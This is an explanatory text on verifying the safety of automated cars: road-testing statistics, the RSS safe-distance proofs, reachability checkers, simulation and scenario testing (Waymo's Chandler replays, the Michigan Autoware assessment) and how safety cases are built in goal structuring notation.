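Suppose a car must not fail to see a crossing pedestrian more than once in 100 million miles, and it meets one every 10 miles. It can then miss at most one in 10 million. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can split the permitted 5% error equally between the encounter rate and the miss rate. Showing the miss rate at 97.5% confidence takes 37 million crossings without a miss, which would require 370 million miles of ordinary driving but only 3.7 million in places with ten crossings a mile. Engineers can also reduce the driving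 needed by running new software on old recordings. The reduced mileage is enough only if the crossings in the test are as difficult as those the car will meet in service, and busy downtown crossings in daylight may be easier than those on a dark arterial road.

Redundancy appears to reduce the required testing by much more. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million crossings. A developer could verify each sensor with about 30,000 crossings, whereas testing the pair together would take 300 million.

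The two sensors can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose both work almost perfectly in clear weather, but 1% of crossings happen in heavy rain, when each sensor misses one person in 100. Each sensor still misses only one in 10,000 overall. In the rain, both miss the same person once in 10,000 crossings, or once in a million crossings across all weather. Assuming independence would give one in 100 million, which makes the car look 100 times safer than it is. Betschinske and colleagues describe a statistical model by Berk and others that allows for such dependence, but its result depends on how strong the dependence is. That is as hard to measure here as Butler and Finelli found it to be for parallel versions of a program.

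Extra sensors also don't fix a weakness in how the system processes their data. Uber's car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Both the radar and the lidar detected Herzberg in the first half-second, but all the sensor data fed one path prediction, which was wrong.

Simulation can supply one of the missing factors, the chance that a perception error leads to a crash. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and fed false information to the driving software in 9,661 of them. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in an object's angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Shifting objects in a straight line brought vehicles closer together but didn't significantly increase collisions. These results can help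 a developer decide which errors to reduce first. They apply to one kind of intersection, and calculating a crash rate from them would also require knowing how often a real car makes each error.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including sequential tests, Bayesian statistics and simulated driving. They found that all ten had gaps or substantial weaknesses and that none could entirely replace driving on real roads. Their worked example was emergency braking, a much simpler function than driving a car.

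## Safety guarantees derived from driving rules

A mathematical proof can cover situations that nobody has tested. If a developer proves that a car obeying certain rules never runs into the vehicle ahead, the result holds for every combination of speeds and gaps. But it holds only under the proof's assumptions, such as a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake.

No rules can keep a car out of every collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car boxed in on a highway, which can do nothing if another car swerves into it. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore aims to guarantee that an automated car never *causes* a collision. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They turned the duty of care in negligence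 law into five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

### The safe following distance

The simplest case is one car following another along a lane. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the follower is still accelerating. The follower takes a moment to respond and then brakes less sharply than the front car. The smallest safe gap is

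d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v, the follower's speed, and u, the front car's speed
- ρ, the follower's response time
- a, the most the follower may accelerate during that time
- b, the least the follower will brake afterwards
- B, the most the front car will brake

The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The formula then subtracts the last term, the front car's braking distance.

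*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study funded by Intel, calculates safe following gaps for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph). The follower takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 0.3 g. If it then brakes at 0.6 g or more, and the front car at no more than 1 g, the follower travels at most 12.9 metres before braking and 59.5 metres while braking. The front car travels at least 31.9 metres, so the gap must be at least 40.5 metres, or 1.6 seconds of driving at the initial speed.

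Each row below changes one value in that example. The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

| Change | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 m | 1,980 |
| Follower responds in 1 second | 60.9 m | 1,360 |
| Follower may brake at only 0.3 g | 100 m | 860 |
| Follower may brake at only 0.05 g, as on ice | 695 m | 130 |
| Front car brakes at no more than 0.6 g | 19.3 m | 3,700 |
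| Front car could stop instantly | 72.4 m | 1,160 |

An extra half-second of response time adds 20 metres. A slow connection could easily cause such a delay in cars that send part of their driving computation to remote computers. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to these cars.

The proof works by induction. While the gap is larger than d, the follower may drive normally. Once the gap is smaller, the follower has its response time to react, then must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The distance d leaves enough room for this, so the cars can't touch. The same argument applies each time the gap shrinks, so it covers the whole journey. The follower never has to predict traffic further ahead than one emergency stop.

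The original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the follower. Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can fail when the follower has the better brakes, because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. If the front car brakes at 0.3 g and the follower at 0.6 g, the follower needs much less distance to stop, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero at 56 mph. But the follower gains 2.2 metres on the front car before slowing to the same speed, so it would hit the front car if the gap were smaller than that. The researchers added a correction for such cases. Other researchers have since used a computer to check the logic of the following-distance rule step by step, in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023).

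### What counts as the car's fault

Two cars in neighbouring lanes are often too close lengthwise but far enough apart sideways. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if both distances are unsafe, and the required response depends on which became unsafe last. A car that drifts towards its neighbour has to stop drifting. If one car doesn't respond properly, the other must try to escape. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* explains that the escaping car may cross lane markings, provided it doesn't cause a different collision.

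Hidden road users are harder to handle. On a highway, the car in front may hide a stopped vehicle and swerve around it at the last moment. A following car at 30 metres per second (67 mph) that can brake at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered it unrealistic to keep that much distance in normal traffic, so they let the following car assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If that assumption is wrong and the following car hits the stopped vehicle, they accept that there may be nobody clearly responsible.

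RSS also assumes that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle won't enter the road above a certain speed. If that speed is set low, a car could pass the double-parked SUV in Santa Monica at 17 mph, hit the girl and still count as blameless. But the assumed speed can vary with place and conditions, so a regulator could require a higher value near schools at drop-off time, which would force cars to slow down.

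Intel publicly claimed more than the proof establishes. Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017) reports the company's claim that a car in a "safe state" cannot cause an accident, whatever other vehicles do. Yet an RSS car can run into the car in front if that car brakes harder than the assumed limit. The claim holds only because under RSS the front car is then to blame, and a court might not agree. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) makes the same logic explicit in its "no comet" assumption, under which the car isn't responsible for a collision caused by a comet.

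A car guaranteed not to cause crashes can still be hit by other drivers. Under RSS, a driver who hits a Waymo from behind would generally be responsible, so many of Waymo's injury crashes could still happen under such a guarantee.

### Agreeing on the assumptions

The numbers in an RSS formula are choices. Assuming that the front car brakes at no more than 0.6 g halves the gap in the earlier example and nearly doubles the traffic a lane can carry, but any car with good brakes can brake harder than that. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes such choices as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values.

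IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE (2022), lists the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model has to include for a set of driving scenarios. When one car follows another, for example, the model needs an assumption about how hard the front car might brake. The standard doesn't require RSS or any other particular model.

According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and following it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding and validating values for the assumptions. Two developers could choose different values and so keep quite different gaps while both following the standard.

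### Checking everywhere another car could go

A car can also calculate everywhere that other road users could reach in the next few seconds. A vehicle's reachable set is the set of all states it could be in at a given time. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, define a plan as safe if the space the automated car occupies never overlaps the space that others might occupy. The calculation allows for sensor noise and disturbances up to stated limits.

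These sets grow quickly. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared or brake at 8. Its possible positions cover a stretch of 5.5 metres after one second, 22 metres after two, and 44 metres after three. Another car that avoided all of that space would often have no acceptable plan in traffic.

*Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, by Pek and Althoff, describes a method that checks an escape route along with the planned path. The ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path based on what other drivers will most likely do. The verifier then calculates every legal movement those drivers could make and finds the latest point on the path from which the car could still escape. It adds an emergency manoeuvre from that point to a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing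 still in a suitable place. The car may start along the path only if the verifier has found both a safe first part and an emergency manoeuvre. If the next check fails, the car can follow the previous emergency manoeuvre.

The calculation has to finish before the car's next control decision, usually within 10 to 100 milliseconds according to *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019). It takes longer on crowded streets because there are more road users to consider. The method in Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* therefore starts with a rough calculation that overestimates where others could go, and refines it if time allows. If time runs out, the car relies on the overestimate, which makes it more cautious without making it less safe.

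Researchers have run such checks on real vehicles, including a Cadillac SRX changing lanes. Pek and Althoff generated random steering and acceleration commands for a BMW 7-series to test whether the verifier could keep the car safe, and measured how often it would intervene in recorded city traffic. They concluded that the method could drastically reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. The tests are good evidence that the calculation can run fast enough on a car, but much weaker evidence about its effect on accidents, partly because drivers in a recording can't react to what the automated car does.

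### A simple checker for a complex planner

Pek and Althoff's verifier works with any planner, including large learned ones that nobody can fully verify. Engineers can let such a planner drive and prove the safety of only a smaller program that can overrule it. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a common version of this design, called the simplex architecture. A decision module monitors a safety condition, such as the RSS following distance. If the condition fails, the module hands control to a simple backup that carries out the required response, such as braking. The module returns control to the planner only once the condition holds with some margin.

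This is similar to the steering limit on the German roadworks vehicle, which let engineers demand less of the software that kept it on the shoulder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that, without a checker, any change to the planning software would require a developer to start collecting test miles again. The proof still applies to a new planner as long as the checker stays the same.

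*SanDRA* (2025) uses a language model to choose driving actions. For each action, the system calculates which movements are possible within the traffic rules and removes those that would violate the safe distance. It prepares an emergency manoeuvre at the same time. If the system's assumptions hold, a poor choice by the language model does not make the car unsafe.

A checker enforces only the rules in its specification. A checker that only prevents collisions would let a car pass a stopped school bus if the road were clear. Someone would have to add the school-bus rule, and the car would still have to recognise the bus and its signals.

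### When the assumptions fail

The proof doesn't cover anyone the car hasn't detected, because Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. A checker also depends on the car classifying each road user correctly. In the Uber crash, a checker relying on the label "vehicle" would have calculated the wrong set of movements for a pedestrian. Giving the checker its own sensors and recognition software would reduce this dependence but make the checker more complex.

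Overestimating the car's own braking ability can also cause a severe crash. Suppose the follower in the 40.5-metre example expects to brake at 0.6 g, but worn brakes or a slippery patch allow only 0.3 g. In the formula's worst case, it would hit the stopped front car at about 42 mph. Local weather data may not prevent this, because braking depends on the surface under each tyre. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking on a cleared track in the snow while the follower, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice.

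A car that always planned for the worst possible road would be useless. The researchers imagine an icy valley where the front car slides down one side, up the other and back into the car behind. Even a very large gap might not prevent that crash, and other drivers would hardly tolerate gaps of a kilometre on a warm summer day. The researchers propose dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as flat dry road or a hill with possible ice, and proving safety separately within each. The car would switch to a more cautious set when, for example, it approached a bridge in near-freezing weather or saw a ball roll into the street. This keeps gaps short in good conditions, but the proof doesn't cover the probability that the car has chosen the wrong set.

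Other drivers also break the assumptions. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the RSS proof places constraints on everyone in the scene, and *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow the rules exactly. A driver who cuts in a few metres ahead of an automated vehicle and then brakes can cause a crash that no response by the vehicle could prevent.

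Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on other people's common sense. Their own guarantee has a similar weakness, since it relies on other road users moving *legally*. They can adjust the prediction for a driver who is already breaking the rules, but not for every violation that might come next. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aptly call the guarantee "legal safety" in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*.

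### What statistics still have to cover

Proponents of RSS reply that a proof can be useful without covering everything. If the driving decisions are safe whenever the car perceives its surroundings correctly, developers need road data only to measure how often perception goes wrong. They can test perception on recordings, but they can't reliably test a new planner that way because its decisions change how other drivers behave.

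Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one dangerous perception error in a billion hours, a target that would take more than a billion hours of driving to confirm for a single system. They propose three separate systems, using different sensors, that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The vote goes wrong only if at least two make the same mistake. There are three possible pairs and two kinds of mistake, missing a real danger and reporting a false one, so the chance of an error is at most

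6cp²

Here p is the highest chance that any one system makes either kind of mistake in an hour. The factor c accounts for systems that tend to fail together, and equals 1 if their mistakes are independent. With c at 1, each system is allowed to make each kind of mistake about once in 77,000 hours. The researchers estimate that around 100,000 hours of data would then be enough, a 10,000-fold reduction.

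The reduction in test data depends on c. In the earlier example of a camera and a radar in heavy rain, c was 100, so each system would have to be ten times as reliable, and testing it would take ten times as much data. Collecting that much data may still be feasible, but Butler and Finelli's problem still applies, because any two systems may make the same kind of mistake together only about once in six billion hours, which is too rare for anyone to measure c directly.

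The assumptions about other drivers also need evidence, though it may be easier to collect. A front car that brakes harder than assumed will usually not cause a crash, because the follower is seldom both at the minimum gap and accelerating. A fleet should therefore record many such violations for every collision they cause, and could estimate the violation rate from far fewer miles than the crash rate. It can't measure how often its sensors miss road users in the same way, unless a separate sensor or a person reviewing the recordings finds the ones they missed.

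## Testing in simulation and staged scenarios

A scenario test puts an automated driving system into a chosen situation, so the developer doesn't have to wait for that situation to occur on the road. The test can check assumptions used in a formal proof, such as that the car will detect a hazard in time.

To test how a system handles a car cutting in from the next lane, engineers describe the situation with a few numbers, such as the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. They vary these numbers, run the system on many combinations and compare each outcome with a reference, which may be "no collision" or what a good human driver would have achieved.

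To turn the results into an estimate of risk, the engineers also need to know how often each situation occurs. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe the calculation as a sum over all scenarios:

risk = sum of (how often it occurs × chance of a crash × harm if there is one)

A pass rate on hard cases alone is a poor measure of risk on the road, because risk also depends on how often each kind of case occurs. In an invented example, a car meets a gentle cut-in every 10 miles and crashes in one of every 10 million. It meets a severe cut-in every 10,000 miles and crashes in one of every 1,000. Gentle cut-ins then cause a crash every 100 million miles and severe ones every 10 million, so severe cut-ins cause ten times as many crashes although they are 1,000 times as rare.

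Scenarios come from expert knowledge, crash records and recordings of everyday driving. Simulation can run many of them quickly without endangering anyone. Track and road tests are slower, but engineers need them to check the simulation.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo used this method to test whether its software would have avoided real fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They could use only 72, because the rest lacked records or a suitable map, happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, or involved no vehicle that a Waymo could replace in simulation. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that Waymo would use the reconstructions.

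The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. They timed its approach so that the two parties would still collide if neither reacted, and assumed the other party never tried to avoid the crash. They ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | No collision | Less severe collision | Same collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected action started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
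| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) says that the software avoided or mitigated 100% of the other crashes. The degree of mitigation varied widely. In one case, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%.

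The perfect score in the top row shows only that the cars don't repeat the original drivers' mistakes. Those drivers had run red lights, turned across traffic or drifted out of their lanes, and software avoids most such crashes just by obeying signals and staying in its lane. The score can't reveal mistakes that only software makes, such as driving between the cones into a closed freeway lane.

The bottom row has a selection problem. The sample contains only fatal crashes, so every human in it failed to avoid one. A different human might also have avoided many of these crashes. The sample also leaves out the dangerous moments that people in Chandler handled well, some of which Waymo's software might have handled badly.

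The reconstructions add further uncertainty. Each models a single version of events, based largely on police records and mostly without the surrounding traffic, and the simulated sensors performed at their average level. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the software avoided some intersection crashes by small margins, so slightly different speeds or positions could have changed the outcome. The result is more robust for 20 of the 32 avoided crashes in the bottom row, where the software didn't need to brake hard or swerve.

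### An attentive driver as the reference

Waymo addressed the selection problem by comparing its software with a model of a good driver instead of the people who crashed. It calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues applied NIEON to the Chandler crashes in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a study that Waymo released in 2022 and SAE International published in 2026.

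The model's reaction time depends on how long a person would need to realise that something unexpected is happening, which takes longer when the evidence builds up gradually. Waymo fitted these times to recordings of people who were looking at the road. After that time, the model driver brakes, reaching about 0.85 g within 0.3 seconds, and can also swerve. The researchers acknowledge that no real driver is so consistently attentive.

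They compared the two in the 16 cases where Waymo's software had needed to brake hard or swerve:

| | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions is weak evidence. More convincingly, Waymo's software had a lower injury risk than the model driver in all six cases where at least one of them crashed. If the two were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 64. The software did better mainly because it responded earlier. In three of the six cases, the model driver had not started to brake or swerve before the impact.

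As with the Santa Monica collision, the comparison can't show whether a careful person would have approached more slowly, because the model driver takes over from Waymo's software only at the last moment. In one Chandler case, the human had been driving just below the speed limit, while the Waymo was driving at the limit. The model driver started at the Waymo's higher speed and reacted too late, and the injury risk was slightly higher than in the original crash.

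Waymo also uses the model as a pass mark in a much larger programme of thousands of situations taken from human driving, crash records and its own road tests. The programme combines staged tests with simulation, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo compares its system's collisions and injury-causing collisions with the model's in situations that someone else caused. Waymo can make the test harder or easier by changing the model's response time.

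Small changes in the model driver's response time can greatly change the result of the comparison. Suppose the model driver is going 40 mph when an obstacle appears 32 metres ahead. With a response time of half a second, it stops after 30.6 metres. With a full second, it hits the obstacle at about 25 mph, and software that hit it at 20 mph would count as better than the model driver. Waymo bases its response times on human data, but the choice is important enough that someone outside the company should check it.

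### Making rare events common

Tests against a reference driver don't produce a crash rate. A developer can get one by simulating everyday traffic and counting crashes, but nearly all the simulated miles are uneventful. If a car crashes three times per million miles, measuring its rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, or 32 million miles. At 25 mph that is 146 years of driving, and a single simulator running 100 times faster than real time would need almost 18 months.

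A company with thousands of computers can simulate enough miles to test for ordinary crashes, but testing for deaths would require billions of miles for every new release. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue that rarity hinders development as well as testing, because dangerous combinations of traffic's many variables are so rare that a neural network trained on ordinary driving learns little about them.

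Importance sampling deals with the testing problem. The simulator makes dangerous situations more common than they really are, then gives each one less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the real probability of situation x and q(x) its probability in the simulator, the weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). After n simulations, the estimated crash probability is

(1/n) × [w(x₁)c(x₁) + w(x₂)c(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)c(xₙ)]

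where c is 1 if the simulation ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose one cut-in in 100,000 is severe, and the car crashes in a tenth of the severe ones and in none of the others. Its true crash probability is one in a million per cut-in. A tester makes half of the simulated cut-ins severe, so each severe one has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 1/50,000. In 2,000 simulations, about 1,000 cut-ins are severe and 100 end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × (1/50,000) / 2,000, or one in a million, which matches the true probability. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 1,800 simulations this way, and about 96 million if severe cut-ins appear only at their real rate.

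Many vehicles act at every moment in real traffic, so testers have to decide which vehicles' behaviour to change and when. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at well-chosen moments. The training data included only moments when a crash was possible. They tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

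The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, only if every situation that could lead to a crash remains possible in the simulator and the weights use the correct real-world probabilities.

An unbiased estimate can still make a car look too safe in almost every test. Suppose the car in the cut-in example also has a software fault that makes it crash in one of every million ordinary cut-ins, which doubles its true crash rate. The test includes only about 1,000 ordinary cut-ins, so it has a 0.1% chance of triggering the fault. In 999 tests out of 1,000, the tester would report about half the true rate. In the remaining one, a single crash with a weight of 2 would push the estimate to about 500 times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased because the average over all these tests equals the true rate.

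Testers have to predict which situations are dangerous before they know how the car fails. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes that prediction with a model of human driving. At each critical moment, the simulator finds the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more probable, while all the others drive normally. It also mixes in some natural behaviour to allow for wrong predictions. But if the car fails in a situation that a human would find easy, the test could take a long time to find the failure.

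### The 2026 Michigan assessment

In October 2026, the same team, based mainly at the University of Michigan, tried out a complete assessment, mostly on the open-source driving system Autoware (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). The assessment treats the car as a black box, so an outside tester could use it without the developer's help.

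One half of the assessment resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across traffic. For cut-ins, the researchers took 11,701 real examples from a public data set and sorted the possible combinations of speed and gap by how hard the car would have to brake. They left out the trivial and impossible combinations and drew more test cases from the hardest. The 14 skills had 783 cases in total, each run three times in simulation. The car failed a skill if it collided even once.

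Autoware passed six skills: responding to cut-ins, following another car, coping with a vehicle that strays over from a neighbouring lane, yielding at crosswalks, passing a stopped vehicle and obeying traffic lights. It failed the other eight:

| Situation | Cases | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the car's lane | 51 | 71% |
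| Another vehicle turns left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Car turns right | 37 | 32% |
| Car merges into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right | 72 | 3% |
| Car turns left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

The other half of the assessment uses importance sampling to measure a crash rate. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test town, and crashed about once every 330 miles after weighting. Human drivers in Michigan crash once every 333,000 miles, so Autoware's rate was about 1,000 times as high. The researchers gave Autoware the exact position of every other road user, so these crashes came from bad decisions rather than perception errors. Autoware would probably have done worse with real sensors.

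During the laps, the researchers also found faults they had not been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position relative to the car, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection to yield to a vehicle facing a red light, because its predictions did not account for traffic signals.

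The roundabout fault also casts doubt on the driving test. The researchers claim 95% confidence that a car that passes every case has the skill, but they assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Autoware got stuck at only one position and handled similar encounters, so a grid of test cases could easily have missed the fault.

On the real Mcity track, the researchers tested a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, not an ADS. It faced a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road, both mounted on low robotic platforms, in five cases each. It passed all ten, which is encouraging, but if the cases had been drawn at random, a car that fails a quarter of the time would still have had a 6% chance of passing them all. A Lincoln running Autoware also drove on the track among virtual vehicles,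 again without using its own perception. It crashed several times, once into a virtual car that ran a red light.

The assessment shows that outsiders can test a car without its maker's cooperation, and that the method can expose a bad system. It doesn't show how Waymo's or Baidu's cars would score, because the researchers didn't test them.

### What makes a simulation credible

The accuracy of a simulated crash rate depends on the models used to produce it. Op den Camp and de Gelder want developers to document how they have validated their models of sensors, vehicles and people, as well as the scenario database and the test-track equipment.

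The most direct check of a simulator is to run the same situation on a track and in simulation, and compare when the car brakes, what path it takes and how close it comes to a collision. Engineers can also replay situations recorded on the road. Agreement in easy cases isn't enough, since a simulator may reproduce gentle braking well and still be wrong about a full stop on a wet road.

Sensor models need to reproduce poor performance as well as typical performance, because crashes may well happen when sensors perform far below average. In the first Chandler study, Waymo checked its simulated sensors against real recordings, but it modelled their average performance. Waymo was more cautious about delays in the comparison with the attentive driver, where it gave every part of the software a delay that only 5% of real delays exceed.

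Traffic models are harder to check. The researchers adjusted how often the simulated drivers in Michigan made mistakes until the crashes matched the statistics, so the close match between the simulated rate of 2.93 crashes per million miles and the real rate of 3.00 mostly shows that the adjustment worked. They had no local data to check the simulated speeds, traffic density or waiting times. Human crash statistics also don't show how people behave around robotaxis, which they may misread or try to take advantage of.

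The tests also have gaps in coverage. The 14 skills correspond to types of crash that make up 63.3% of all crashes in the surrounding county, but the tests were designed for daylight, dry weather and a speed limit of 30 mph. None of the skills involves a school bus, a construction zone or a flooded road, the situations that led to Waymo's recent recalls. European projects are connecting scenario databases from different countries so that developers can search them together, which should fill some of the gaps.

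Errors in these models directly affect the estimated crash rate. If severe cut-ins happen twice as often as the tester believes, their weights and the estimated rate of crashes they cause should both be twice as large. Running more simulations narrows the interval around the estimate but does not correct this error.

Errors in the model of the car can have an even larger effect. Suppose the car that needs 30.6 metres to stop from 40 mph is tested with obstacles that appear at distances spread evenly between 30 and 40 metres. The simulated car hits 6% of them. If the real car responds a tenth of a second later, it needs 32.4 metres and hits 24%, four times as many. If it also meets such obstacles twice as often as the tester assumed, its true crash rate is eight times the estimate.

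Autoware's crash rate was 1,000 times that of human drivers, so even after correcting for an eightfold error, it would still crash far more often than they do. But the same error could make a car that crashes four times as often as human drivers appear to crash half as often.

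## How a safety case is built and challenged

A simulated crash rate is of little use to reviewers unless they can see the assumptions behind it. A safety case is meant to show them those assumptions. It begins with a broad claim, such as "these cars are acceptably safe to carry passengers in Phoenix", and divides it into narrower claims until a test, calculation or record can support each one.

Other industries have used safety cases for decades, and often adopted them after a disaster. Britain began requiring one for each offshore oil installation after fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

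### The parts and the notation

A claim in a safety case is a statement that must be either true or false. "The car is safe at night" isn't a usable claim until the context specifies which software release the car runs, which streets it uses and what counts as safe. An argument step explains why several smaller claims together support a larger one. Evidence, such as a test report, supports the claims that aren't broken down further. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proof.

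Goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, turns all this into a diagram:

| Part | Name in GSN | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Rectangle |
| Argument step | Strategy | Parallelogram |
| Evidence | Solution | Circle |
| Context | Context | Rectangle with rounded ends |
| Assumption | Assumption | Oval marked A |

In the diagram, solid-headed arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows point to context and assumptions. A small diamond under a claim means nobody has supported it yet. Reviewers can follow the arrows from the top claim to the test reports, or start from a doubtful report and see which claims depend on it. However, diagramming an argument doesn't make its tests any stronger, and a poor argument looks much the same as a good one once every branch ends in a circle, the symbol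 for evidence.

### One branch, from claim to test results

Suppose a company wants to remove the safety drivers from its cars in one city. One branch of its safety case covers pedestrians at night. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The cars pose no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at night in this city |
| Context | One software release, mapped streets with limits up to 35 mph, sunset to sunrise, no snow |
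| Context | "No unreasonable risk" means at most one pedestrian injury crash per 5 million miles |
| Argument step | Deal separately with late detection, wrong predictions, hidden pedestrians and faults |
| Claim | Late detection causes at most one injury crash per 10 million miles |
| Claim | The car detects a pedestrian in its path from at least 40 metres, except in one encounter in 5,000 |
| Assumptions | The car meets a pedestrian in its path every 100 miles, and one late detection in 20 injures someone |
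| Evidence | 30,000 recorded encounters with one late detection |

Nobody can test the top claim until the company defines "unreasonable", so the context sets a limit of one pedestrian injury crash per 5 million miles. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have one about every 2.9 million miles, day and night together, so the limit is somewhat stricter, and the company would have to defend it. The company then allots half of the permitted risk to late detection and the rest to the other three problems, each of which needs its own branch.

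The 40 metres is based on stopping distance. At 35 mph, a car that takes half a second to respond and can brake at only 0.4 g on a wet street needs 39 metres to stop. The detection rate is based on the assumptions that the car would meet 100,000 pedestrians in its path in 10 million miles and that one late detection in 20 would injure someone. If one injury crash is permitted over that distance, the company can allow 20 late detections, or one in 5,000 encounters.

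To collect the evidence, the cars drive about 3 million miles at night with supervisors aboard. Reviewers look for pedestrians in recordings from a separate thermal camera, because the car's log omits any people the car failed to detect. They find one late detection in 30,000 encounters. The 95% upper bound for a Poisson count of one is 4.74, so the true rate is probably below one in 6,300. Late detection should then cause at most one injury crash per 12.6 million miles, which is within the limit.

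A reviewer also needs to know how the company chose these encounters. Op den Camp and de Gelder recommend supplying all tests and results for each requirement, with an explanation of how the tests cover the operational design domain (ODD). A company that supplies only a pass rate could have omitted tests on the streets where its cars perform badly.

### A doubt about people lying in the road

A reviewer might notice that none of the 30,000 pedestrians was lying down. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, had a similar gap. According to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), it had never observed anyone lying in a lane on public roads, so it staged such encounters on test tracks to collect data.

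The reviewer has found a defeater, a specific doubt that would undermine a claim or a step in the argument if it were true. The company can't dismiss this one just because people rarely lie in the road. If its cars meet such a person once every 2 million miles at night and always hit them, the rate of these crashes alone would be two and a half times the limit for all pedestrian crashes.

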